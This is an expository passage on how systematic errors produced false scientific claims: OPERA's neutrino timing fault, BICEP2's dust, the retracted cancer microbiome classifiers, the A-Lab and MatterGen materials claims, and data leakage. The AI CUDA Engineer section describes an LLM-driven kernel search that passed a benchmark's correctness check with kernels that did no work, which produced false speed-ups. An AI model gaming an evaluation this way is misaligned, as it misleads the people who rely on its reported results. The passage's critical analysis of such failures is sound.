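The team surveyed the distance to within 20 centimeters, which light crosses in less than a nanosecond. Timing the neutrinos was harder because CERN made them in bursts 10,500 nanoseconds long, and any proton in a burst could have produced a given neutrino. Adam and colleagues therefore recorded the shape of each burst, added the shapes together, and compared the total with the distribution of arrival times for 16,111 neutrinos. The time shift that made the two curves fit best gave the travel time.

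The comparison also needed clocks in Switzerland and Italy that agreed to within a few nanoseconds. Matching GPS receivers and atomic clocks at both laboratories took care of this on the surface. But GPS signals do not reach the inside of a mountain, so at Gran Sasso the time had to travel further:

1. A GPS clock on the surface sent out a pulse every millisecond.
2. An optical fiber 8.3 kilometers long carried the pulse underground as a flash of light. A receiver turned it into an electrical signal for OPERA's Master Clock. This took 40,996 nanoseconds.
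3. The Master Clock used the signal to reset itself every 0.6 seconds, and kept time in between with its own oscillator. It passed the time on to the detector's electronics, which took another 4,263 nanoseconds.
4. The electronics put a time on each neutrino, with a correction of some tens of nanoseconds for the detector's response.

The team had to correct for all these delays. The two longest add up to more than 45,000 nanoseconds, so an error of about 0.13 percent in their sum would be enough to produce the reported effect.

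Adam and colleagues knew this and checked the chain carefully. They measured the fiber's delay in 2006 by sending signals in both directions and in 2007 by carrying an atomic clock from one end to the other, and got the same result. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the GPS link, and its German counterpart checked it with portable equipment. The analysts also worked blind, using outdated calibration values until the end so they could not steer the analysis towards a result they wanted.

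They also compared subsets of the data. The neutrinos were early in 2009, 2010 and 2011, and in both of the bursts that CERN sent in each cycle. High-energy and low-energy neutrinos were early by similar amounts. This consistency is strong evidence against a statistical fluctuation, but a clock off by a constant amount would also have produced it.

#### Why a shorter pulse gave the same answer

Many physicists suspected that the long bursts had skewed the result. If the neutrinos at the start of a burst differed slightly from those at the end, or the team had modeled the burst's shape wrongly, the best-fitting shift would be wrong. CERN therefore made a special beam in October and November 2011, with pulses only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart. The team could now match each neutrino to a single pulse and time it directly, without fitting curves.

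The 20 usable neutrinos that OPERA recorded from this beam arrived an average of 62.1 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds. This average was more precise than the 57.8 nanoseconds from the team's revised main analysis, which used 15,223 neutrinos.

The short-pulse test timed the new neutrinos with the same GPS clock, fiber, Master Clock and electronics as the old ones. It ruled out the long bursts as a source of the systematic error, b, but left the rest of b unchanged. CERN therefore overstated the result when it said, in an update to its press release *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, that the test confirmed the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement. A research agent runs a similarly limited test when it repeats an experiment with new random seeds but keeps the same scoring script.

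#### The fiber and the oscillator

CERN stopped the beam for the winter, and at the start of December Adam and colleagues measured the fiber's delay again. It was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006. By mid-February 2012, they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable at the Master Clock.

The loose cable let less light through, so the electrical signal in the receiver rose more slowly and took longer to reach the level at which the circuit registered a pulse. The Master Clock therefore reset itself late and ran 73 nanoseconds behind, which made every neutrino's recorded arrival time 73 nanoseconds too early. When the team reconnected the cable properly, the delay returned to its old value.

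They found a second fault that had the opposite effect, making neutrinos look slower than they were. The Master Clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, and the error grew to as much as 74 nanoseconds by the end of each 0.6-second cycle. Correcting only the fiber would have turned the 57.8-nanosecond lead into a lag of about 15 nanoseconds. With both corrections, the lead was 6.5 nanoseconds, within the statistical uncertainty of about 7 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty of about 8.

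#### Evidence from other detectors

ICARUS, another detector under Gran Sasso, also recorded neutrinos from the short pulses. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported only seven, but the neutrinos' average arrival time was within 0.3 nanoseconds of that expected for light, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0.

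| Measurement | Neutrinos | Lead over light (nanoseconds) | Fiber from the surface clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA, September 2011 | 16,111 | 60.7 | OPERA's, badly connected |
| OPERA, revised analysis, November 2011 | 15,223 | 57.8 | OPERA's, badly connected |
| OPERA, short pulses | 20 | 62.1 | OPERA's, badly connected |
| ICARUS, short pulses | 7 | 0.3 | Separately calibrated path |
| OPERA, corrected, July 2012 | 15,223 | 6.5 | OPERA's, with the delay corrected |

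The timing of ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA's, although CERN described it as independent. Antonello and colleagues used the same timing equipment at CERN, the same GPS link and the same surface clock. They had their own detector and their own timing path into the mountain, which they calibrated in December 2011. This overlap made the comparison better at locating the fault, because an error in any shared part would have shifted both results. The difference of about 60 nanoseconds therefore had to come from the parts they did not share. ICARUS alone could not have ruled out an error in the GPS link.

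A test that used cosmic rays instead of neutrinos from CERN showed when the fault had begun. Cosmic rays produce muons, particles that can travel a long way through rock. The mountain at Gran Sasso is thin enough in one direction for some of them to arrive horizontally, cross OPERA, and then cross a second detector, LVD, about 160 meters further on. If both detectors' clocks are stable, the average difference between the two recorded times should stay the same from year to year.

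Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 such muons in data from 2007 to 2012. OPERA's clock had shifted by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, between August 2008 and December 2011, and was back to normal in early 2012. LVD had three clocks that agreed throughout, so the shift was in OPERA. The neutrinos had been equally early in 2009, 2010 and 2011 because all three years fell within the period of the fault.

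The original calibrations of the fiber were therefore correct when the team made them, and the fault appeared afterwards. Both detectors had been recording the muons since 2007, and most of the 306 had already arrived by September 2011, so the same comparison could probably have revealed the problem before the announcement. The two teams had originally started looking for shared events to study cosmic ray showers.

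OPERA disclosed the two possible faults on 23 February 2012, five months after its announcement. CERN ran the short pulses again in May, and on 8 June it announced that OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and a fourth detector, Borexino, had all measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light. This public correction came less than nine months after OPERA's announcement, but the loose connection had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

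### BICEP2, 2014 to 2015

According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded enormously in the first fraction of a second. This expansion would have produced gravitational waves that left a faint swirling pattern in the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation that Penzias and Wilson found in 1964. Cosmologists call such patterns B-modes. The variations in density that later grew into galaxies cannot produce them directly, so B-modes of the right size would be very good evidence for inflation.

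Physicists usually express the strength of the waves as r, the tensor-to-scalar ratio, which compares the variations caused by gravitational waves with those caused by differences in density. If r is zero, there were no such waves. BICEP1, an earlier telescope, had found only that r was below 0.70.

Its successor, BICEP2, observed from the South Pole between 2010 and 2012. It had a 26-centimeter aperture and 512 sensitive detectors, and it spent about 590 days on a patch covering roughly 1 percent of the sky. Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, reported more B-mode polarization than they could explain without gravitational waves, an excess of more than five standard deviations. Their best fit was r = 0.20 (+0.07/−0.05), and they disfavored r = 0 at seven standard deviations.

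The signal was strong, and its pattern looked right. Inflation predicts that the B-modes should be most prominent at an angular size of around two degrees, and the excess was in that range. Galaxies also create B-modes by bending the background's light, but mostly at much smaller angles. The main reason for doubt was that the European Space Agency's Planck satellite had already put r below 0.11 using its temperature maps. That limit, however, depended on assumptions about the early universe that theorists could relax.

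#### What the team checked

Ade and colleagues tested the telescope by repeatedly splitting its data into two halves that should show the same sky, for example by the direction the telescope was moving, and subtracting one map from the other. A real pattern in the sky cancels out, while many instrumental faults remain. The team found nothing large enough to matter in these "jackknife" tests. They also measured imperfections in the detectors and simulated their effects, which were much smaller than the excess.

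There was nothing wrong with the telescope. Ade, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *BICEP2 / Keck Array V*, found the excess again with a set of similar telescopes. But these observed the same part of the sky at 150 gigahertz, the only frequency BICEP2 had used. Like OPERA's short pulses, the new observations tested one explanation but not the one that turned out to be correct.

That explanation was dust in our galaxy. The grains line up with the galaxy's magnetic field and give off polarized microwaves, which can also contain B-modes. The team had chosen a part of the sky where it expected little dust. Ade and colleagues compared their maps with several models of polarized dust, which predicted a signal five to ten times too weak to explain the one they had measured. They could rule out synchrotron radiation, which fast electrons emit in magnetic fields, more confidently because they had another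 satellite's actual measurements at 23 gigahertz.

The dust models were based on much less data. Hardly anyone had measured how strongly dust was polarized in such clean parts of the sky, so the models relied on typical values from elsewhere. For one model, the team had used a map from slides that Planck scientists had shown at a conference. The team dropped this model before publication because it could not quantify the uncertainty. Older BICEP1 data at 100 gigahertz provided a second frequency for comparison, but those data were noisy, and in the published version they disfavored dust by only 1.7 standard deviations.

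#### How a second frequency separates dust from the background

A telescope that observes at one frequency measures only the sum of the two signals. Call the pattern from the early universe s and the pattern from dust d, both as they appear at 150 gigahertz. Leaving out noise, BICEP2 measured

y₁₅₀ = s + d

Astronomers express these signals relative to the known spectrum of the microwave background, so s is the same at every frequency. Dust gets brighter at higher frequencies. At 353 gigahertz, the highest frequency at which Planck measured polarization, the dust signal is about 25 times as strong in these units. Planck therefore measured

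y₃₅₃ = s + 25d

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives d = (y₃₅₃ − y₁₅₀)/24, and then s = y₁₅₀ − d. With only the first equation, more observing time could not have separated s from d. The dust corresponds to b here, although, like the perytons, it is a real signal.

In practice the calculation is harder, because Planck's maps of this small region were much noisier than BICEP2's and the factor of 25 is an estimate. The teams therefore correlated the maps. A pattern that appears in both the 150 and the 353 gigahertz maps, and grows with frequency in the expected way, must come largely from dust. Noise in the two instruments is unrelated, so it averages out.

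Doubts about the dust models grew within weeks of the announcement. In May 2014 the physicists Raphael Flauger, Colin Hill and David Spergel argued that the available data could not distinguish dust from gravitational waves. In September the Planck team published measurements of polarized dust. Scaled down to 150 gigahertz, the dust signal in BICEP2's field was about as strong as the entire excess, though the uncertainty was large.

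The BICEP2, Keck and Planck teams then combined their data and announced the result on 30 January 2015, ten and a half months after BICEP2's announcement. Most of the signal came from dust, and what remained was compatible with no gravitational waves. The teams replaced the estimate of r = 0.20 with an upper limit of 0.12 at 95 percent confidence. By 2021 the BICEP and Keck teams had lowered this limit to 0.036, using more sensitive telescopes that observed at several frequencies. Inflation may still have happened, since many versions of the theory predict a smaller r.

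### What the uncertainties left out

Blondlot's measurements seemed precise because the screw that moved the glowing strip through the spectrum could position it to a fraction of a millimeter. That precision did not affect whether the observer would see the strip brighten when there were no rays. Estimating that error required trials in which the observer did not know whether the rays were there.

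OPERA estimated its systematic uncertainty much more carefully. In the November version, Adam and colleagues listed twelve sources of error and estimated each. They allowed 1.0 nanosecond for the fibers at Gran Sasso, but the actual error was 73.2 nanoseconds. The allowance was a reasonable estimate of how precisely they had measured the delay in 2006 and 2007. It did not cover any later change in the delay, which a new measurement just before the announcement would have revealed.

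BICEP2's range for r did not account for dust. The data differed by seven standard deviations from what would be expected in a universe with neither gravitational waves nor polarized dust. That result was sound, but it did not show which of the two was present. Ade and colleagues noted in the abstract of the published version that accounting for dust would lower r. In the preprint, subtracting their best estimate of the dust reduced the significance only from 7.0 to 5.9 standard deviations, and that figure depended on the dust models being roughly right.

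A reported significance of six or seven standard deviations therefore accounts only for the errors that someone has identified and quantified. A fluctuation that large is far less likely than a loose cable or an inadequate model. Once a result has passed about four standard deviations, more evidence of the same kind adds very little, but a modest measurement with different equipment can add a lot. The seven neutrinos measured in ICARUS were more informative than another 15,000 in OPERA would have been.

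Langmuir's symptoms of pathological science would not have helped much in spotting either error. Both teams claimed great accuracy, but so do the teams behind most real discoveries in physics. OPERA proposed no theory, BICEP2 supported one that was already popular, and both answered criticism by collecting or sharing more data.

### How OPERA and BICEP2 announced their results

Both teams announced their results before a journal had reviewed them, and both drew worldwide attention. OPERA presented its result as a problem it wanted help with. Adam and colleagues called it an anomaly and deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation, and the team's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, asked other physicists to examine the measurement. CERN said in its press release that independent measurements were needed before anyone could refute or establish the effect, and that a modification of Einstein's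 theory was an unlikely explanation.

BICEP2 announced its result at a press conference at Harvard on 17 March 2014, and the press release called it the first direct evidence of cosmic inflation. The paper's title was more modest and is still accurate, because the telescope had detected B-modes. The mistake was attributing them to inflation. Ade and colleagues first called it implausible that dust was the main source. The stronger claim had been in the news for three months by the time the paper appeared in a journal in June, where they acknowledged that dust might be bright enough to account for the whole excess.

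OPERA's approach was better because readers of its announcement knew that the result might be an artifact and which measurements would help determine whether it was. Still, Ereditato and Dario Autiero, who had led the measurement, resigned their positions in March 2012 after a vote of no confidence divided the team. Some colleagues had thought even a cautious announcement was premature.

OPERA also had a stronger reason to be cautious. Its result contradicted one of the best-tested theories in physics, so almost everyone, including the team, assumed there was a mistake. BICEP2's result was one many cosmologists had hoped for, and only the size of the signal was a surprise. Einstein and de Haas had also got a result they were hoping for. A team running an experiment like BICEP2 would have to decide beforehand which further measurement it needs, in this case one at a second frequency, and wait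 for it even when the first result is the expected one.

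## Artifacts produced by software and automated laboratories

The errors behind N-rays, the fast neutrinos and the BICEP2 announcement came from observers' eyes, a loose cable and a model of dust, respectively. In three more recent cases, the fault was in software that automatically sorted, fitted or scored far more results than anyone would check by hand. These faults led to a claim that each type of cancer has its own microbes, a robotic laboratory's list of new materials, and a set of computer programs that seemed to run up to a hundred times faster than the standard versions.

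### Microbes that were not in the tumors

In 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that tumors contain microbial DNA, and that the mixture differs enough between cancers for a program to tell them apart. They used 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of genetic sequences from tumors and healthy tissue. They found a distinctive microbial signature in 32 of 33 cancer types. Most of their classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort new ones, were 95 to 100 percent accurate. Some worked on traces of microbial DNA in blood, which suggested that a blood test for cancer might be possible.

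Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious because some of the microbes the classifiers relied on were known only from the ocean, plants or extreme environments. This alone did not prove the results wrong, so they went back to the raw data and found two separate errors, which they describe in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*.

#### How human DNA became bacterial DNA

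A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, called reads. Nearly all the reads from a tumor are human, so anyone looking for microbes has to remove the human reads and identify what remains. The error arose in five steps:

1. The Atlas had already compared every read with a reference human genome. Poore and colleagues kept the reads that had not matched.
2. Such matching is imperfect, so many of these reads were human after all. Gihawi and colleagues compared them with a newer, complete human genome and found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancers they examined.
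3. A program called Kraken compared the remaining reads with 59,974 microbial genomes. It identifies a read by exact matches of at least 31 DNA letters.
4. Many of these genomes were unfinished drafts. Thousands of draft bacterial genomes in public databases contain short stretches of human DNA that got in through contamination and carry the bacterium's label.
5. The database did not include the human genome, so when a human read matched one of the mislabeled stretches, Kraken counted it as bacterial.

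Gihawi and colleagues repeated the count for 156 bladder samples. They removed more human reads first, used only finished bacterial genomes, and added the human genome to the database. These are the average counts per sample for the three genera that Poore and colleagues had found to be most abundant:

| Genus | Reads in the 2020 study | Reads in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
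| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Of the bladder counts of ten reads or more, 98.5 percent were at least ten times too high, and only 0.2 percent were within 50 percent of the new figure.

A database of finished genomes could miss bacteria known only from draft genomes, so Gihawi and colleagues included drafts when they rechecked one tumor. They matched the tumor's reads against all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, finished or draft, and got about 1.4 million matches. When they compared the matching reads with the human genome, 98.1 percent turned out to be human. Adding the human genome to the same database cut the matches to 10,792. The false counts therefore came from leaving the human genome out of the database, and would have appeared whether or not the tumor contained any *Streptococcus*.

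#### How zeros came to identify a cancer

Much of the difference that let the classifiers tell the cancers apart came from the next step, normalization. Inflated counts do not explain why the classifiers worked so well, because they would have been no help if every cancer had contained the same false bacteria in the same amounts.

The samples came from many hospitals and sequencing centers, and technical differences between these can look like differences between cancers. Poore and colleagues tried to remove them with a procedure called Voom-SNM. Voom takes the logarithm of each count relative to the sample's total. Zero has no logarithm, so it adds half a read first:

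value = log₂[(count + 0.5) / (total + 1) × 1,000,000]

After this step, a microbe with no reads has a value of about −1 in a sample with one million total reads and about −3 in a sample with four million, so zero counts no longer all have the same value. SNM then adjusts the values using information about the samples. It is supervised, meaning the analyst specifies which differences to remove and which to keep.

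Gihawi and colleagues could not determine exactly where the normalization went wrong, though they suspected the supervised step. They showed its effect on the data for *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses known from shrimp. Only one sample in the whole collection had any reads of the virus, and it had two. None of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had any. After normalization, 71 of those 79 had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the thousands of other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore find 90 percent of these cancers with one cutoff, and the classifier trained on the normalized data gave this virus more weight than any other microbe.

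The same thing happened with head and neck cancer. All 906 samples had zero reads of a virus called *Mulikevirus*, but normalization gave the 70 samples of healthy tissue lower values than any of the tumors.

To find out how much of the accuracy came from this, Gihawi and colleagues ran a negative control. They selected 12,803 tumors and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with their normalized values, and ran the original study's code. No classifier can do better than guessing from a table of zeros, so any better performance on the normalized values had to come from an artifact. Half of the 32 resulting classifiers detected at least 94 percent of their target cancers, and half correctly rejected at least 90 percent of the others. Fourteen matched or outperformed the published classifiers.

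#### The retraction and what is left of the claim

*Nature* retracted the study in June 2024 because of these criticisms, according to *Correction*, a notice that Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues (2025) published about their own paper, which had cited the study. By the time of the retraction, more than a dozen other studies had used the study's data. One of them, on predicting survival and drug response, was retracted in 2025, according to the review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*.

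Members of the original team still defend their conclusions. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, they point out that another group found microbes specific to cancer types in an independent, carefully decontaminated set of tumors. This is a fair argument that such microbes exist, but it does not validate classifiers that worked equally well on zeros.

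Austin and Korem argued that normalization of this kind can reasonably give rare microbes values associated with a disease. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, calls this a straw man, because he and his colleagues had never said the study was invalid for that reason alone. Austin and Korem may well be right in general. If one type of tumor really contained more microbial DNA than another, the normalized value of a zero count could reflect that difference. But it would then be evidence about the total and not about a shrimp virus, and in this study the totals were mostly human reads.

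*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* extends the recount to 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types, and again finds many of the old counts more than 1,000 times too high. It comes from the same group of critics, so it is not an independent check on their methods. Some tumors certainly contain microbes. *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach cancer, and *The new microbiome on the block* cites decades of experiments supporting the presence of microbes in at least a few tumor types. The failed claim was that nearly every cancer has a microbial signature that a program can recognize.

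### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes powders, heats them and measures the products with X-rays. Software then determines whether each synthesis has worked and, if not, changes the recipe. In November 2023 a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it had attempted. With human help the number rose to 43.

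The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted crystals. The team counted a compound as new if the database listed it as theoretical, meaning it was missing from the main catalog of crystals chemists have made.

#### What the fitting assumes

A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, so a powdered sample produces a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. Different structures can give the same pattern, so chemists cannot read the structure directly from it. Instead, they use a method called Rietveld refinement, in which they propose a structure and a program calculates the pattern it should give. The program then adjusts the spacings, the background, the shape of the peaks and other quantities until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely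 as possible.

The usual score for the fit is

R_wp = √[ Σ w(y − ŷ)² / Σ w y² ]

Here y is the measured intensity at each angle, ŷ is the calculated intensity, and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. A perfect fit scores zero. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026), which describes an agent for this task, gives 5 to 15 percent as typical for laboratory data and cautions that the score can mislead. A high, smooth background increases the denominator, so it can lower the score even when the peaks fit badly. A slightly wrong peak shape can raise the score even when the structure is right. Expert crystallographers therefore inspect the plot before they accept a fit.

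A refinement also assumes that the right structure is among those proposed. If it is not, the program returns the best-fitting version of a wrong structure.

Disorder made this a particular problem for the A-Lab. In many crystals, two metals share one set of positions at random. Such crystals are hard to simulate, so the Materials Project contains only ordered ones, in which each metal has its own positions. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear in the database as an ordered compound that nobody has made. If the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions give nearly the same pattern.

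#### The reanalysis

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, posted his doubts on X soon after the paper came out. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then suggested that they analyze the results together. Their study, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

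They concentrated on 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, which meant that the target made up more than half of the product. The other seven of the 43 were partial successes. They found four kinds of error:

- For 24 of the compounds, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the data contained no evidence of the ordering.
- For 18, the fit was so poor that it could not show what was in the sample. Many of these fits missed strong peaks entirely.
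- For 8, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted, usually a disordered version that was already in the catalog.
- Three were simply known compounds.

Many compounds had more than one of these errors, and only one of the 36 had none.

The crystal predicted for Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern does not have it. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) for pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.20311, about 26 percent of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, and the recipe contained 25 percent nickel. An ordinary mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied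 for many years, therefore explains the result almost exactly.

Another target, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, was probably a variant of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. The ordered and disordered versions of this compound have almost identical X-ray patterns, so no fit of this kind could have shown that the A-Lab had made the ordered one.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from plots in the paper's supplement, which gave them lower-quality data than the A-Lab's, and they did not present their own fits as definitive. They argue that anyone who announces a new material has to show that known materials which could form from the same ingredients explain the data less well, and this argument does not depend on their having the best fit. The A-Lab team had looked mainly for evidence that the target was present.

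#### The reply and the correction

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he wrote, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defense of the A-Lab as a machine for making compounds, but a weak defense of the claim that the compounds were new, since only the ordering would have made most of them new.

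*Nature* published a correction in January 2026. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the original conclusion was correct for 36 of the 40 reported successes, and the other four were inconclusive. The correction gives the number of targets as 57 and limits the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the prediction platform. Helix, a science magazine from Northwestern University, reports that the team inspected the X-ray patterns by hand and found 12 percent of the compounds misattributed.

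These 36 compounds are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, so the correction and the reanalysis conflict less than the matching numbers suggest. The most common objection in the reanalysis was that the product was a known, disordered version of the target. If such a product counts as a successful synthesis in the correction, as it probably does, then a compound can pass the A-Lab's test without being new. The poor fits need not contradict the correction either, because a poor fit only leaves a sample's identity uncertain, and a better analysis may still show that the sample contains the target.

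*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sensibly argues that the A-Lab still demonstrated an automated way to propose, make and characterize inorganic compounds. Separate checks of the compounds' identity and novelty are needed to determine how many are discoveries. The laboratory is still running, and Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes it as a test case for the field's limits.

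#### The same error in a generative model

A year later, the disorder problem also affected MatterGen, Microsoft's program for generating crystal structures, even though its developers knew about the problem. In January 2025 they announced that they had predicted a new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, TaCr₂O₆, and had made a disordered version of it. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the disordered version had the same structure as a compound chemists first reported in 1971, with a slightly different ratio of the two metals. The older compound was in the data the developers had used both to train the model and to check that its predictions were new. The two descriptions of the structure look different until one is rotated by 90 degrees.

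The fit contained a small mistake. Some peaks weaken when the atoms in a crystal vibrate, and also when the mixture of metals at a position changes. The developers' fit set the vibration to zero, which is physically impossible, so the program had to account for the peak heights by changing the mixture. It arrived at one third tantalum, exactly the predicted composition. When Juelsholt allowed the atoms to vibrate, he got about 43 percent tantalum, closer to the known compound's 50 percent than to the target's 33. He acknowledges that his figure could be off because he did not know the details of the instrument. But he got similar figures with several realistic amounts of vibration, which makes the original composition hard to defend.

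### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. This system used language models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, for Nvidia's CUDA platform. It generated many versions of a kernel, tested them and developed the fastest ones further. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning.

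The test program had to check that a kernel gave the right answer and measure how long it took to run. If the PyTorch version takes 2 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 0.02, the speed-up is 2/0.02, or 100. This ratio is a valid measure of speed-up only if both programs did the same work.

Sakana later said that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". It had evaluated the system on KernelBench, a set of programming tasks that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab maintains. The lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how such an exploit works.

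1. The test program runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in a block of memory.
2. It runs the new kernel, which does no computation at all.
3. It reads the kernel's output from the same block of memory, where the correct answer still is.
4. It compares this output with the correct answer, finds that they match, and passes the kernel.
5. The timer has meanwhile recorded how long it takes to do nothing.

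The speed-up can therefore be false even if the clock is accurate. The system's search method made this flaw more harmful. Human programmers might have used the same test for months without noticing the problem, because they write kernels that at least attempt the calculation. A language model can produce a kernel that does nothing without intending to cheat, and a search that generates thousands of versions and keeps the fastest will then favor that kernel, because no working kernel can beat it.

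Checking the timings against memory bandwidth could also have exposed some of the impossible ones. A processor that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second from its memory needs at least half a millisecond to read one gigabyte of input. If a kernel that should process that gigabyte finishes in 0.02 milliseconds, it cannot have read all of it.

Outsiders found the fault within about two days. Robert Lange and others at Sakana had released the best kernels and a dataset of all the kernels they had found, so anybody with a suitable processor could run them. An X user, @main_horse, ran them and found that the system had bypassed the correctness check. Sakana credited this user in a statement dated 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. Sakana said the exploit had let the system avoid the check "in a number of cases", so the exploit does not account for every speed-up.

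Memory reuse is only one way to fool such a test. The Stanford group has also seen generated programs that contain a new kernel but never call it, and programs that use the standard library for the calculation instead. Some timings were wrong because the clock started or stopped at the wrong time. A graphics processor runs separately from the program that instructs it, so a timer that does not wait for the processor can stop before the calculation has finished.

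Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a stricter benchmark and uses language models to screen out incorrect kernels. It still reports kernels that are faster than PyTorch for practical tasks, which suggests that the method was sound but the first test was too weak to measure how well it worked.

### Data leakage

The useless kernel passed because the correct answer was already in the memory where the test program looked for the kernel's output. In the cancer study, the normalized values gave the classifiers information about the answer. Machine-learning researchers call this second problem data leakage, which occurs when information about the test answers gets into the data a model learns from. The test then no longer measures how well the model would do on new cases.

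Suppose a model has to predict from blood samples which of two treatments each patient received, and doctors chose the treatments by tossing a coin. No model can be right more than half the time, except by luck. The researchers test it on 200 patients, but because of a copying error, 80 of them were also in the training data, and the model has memorized their treatments. It gets all 80 right, plus about 60 of the other 120 by guessing, so its accuracy is about 140/200, or 70 percent.

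In general, if a share p of the test cases has leaked and the true accuracy is a, a model that has memorized the leaked cases will score

p + (1 − p)a

which here is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Like other systematic errors, this one would not shrink if the researchers tested more patients and the same share had leaked.

Leakage that comes from preparing the data is harder to notice than duplicates, which are relatively easy to find. A common precaution is to train the model on some of the samples and test it on the rest. That does not help if normalizing all the samples together has already marked each one with its cancer type, because the test samples will carry the same marks as the training samples.

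Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected reviews that had found leakage in published research. In 2023 they counted 294 affected papers across 17 fields, and they later raised the count to 648 papers across 30 fields. They also reexamined studies reporting that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than older statistical methods. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better. The totals show that leakage occurs in many fields, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because they include only papers that somebody has checked and found to be faulty.

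The mistake in the MatterGen work was similar to data leakage. The developers were testing whether the model could generate a new material, but the compound they chose to make was very close to one in its training data. A check against the training data missed this because it treated two descriptions of the same structure as different materials.

### Why the programs passed the results and outsiders did not

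Two of the three announcements contained a number that should have worried people. One reported classifiers that were almost perfect at recognizing dozens of cancers from faint traces of DNA, and the other reported a hundredfold speed-up over software that professional engineers have spent years improving. The A-Lab's success rate of 71 percent was impressive but not obviously impossible, so checking only for scores that are too good would probably have missed the problem. The warning signs were in the individual plots, where strong peaks had no counterpart in the calculated pattern. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the fitting was at a "completely novice human level", so a specialist could have seen the problem by looking at the plots.

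The programs that accepted these results were not independent of the claims they were supposed to check. The kernel test compared the correct answer with itself. The cancer classifiers were tested on values that had gone through the same normalization as the training data. The A-Lab's targets and its criteria for a successful product both came from a database without disordered crystals. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products had identical X-ray patterns, but that the software had classified them as different compounds because their compositions differed.

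The critics each used something from outside the original analysis, and none had to collect a new sample or build a new instrument. Gihawi and colleagues used a complete human genome, and Leeman and colleagues used the catalog of known disordered crystals. The person who tested Sakana's kernels ran them outside the company's own evaluation.

The researchers who found these errors needed access to the right files. Gihawi and colleagues needed the raw counts, the normalized values and the original code to run their test on zeros. With the normalized values alone, they could not have known that a value of 3.078874655 had started as a zero. Juelsholt found the impossible setting in the MatterGen fit because the developers had posted the input file. Leeman and colleagues had to recover data from images, which made it easier for the A-Lab team to argue that better data would support its claims.

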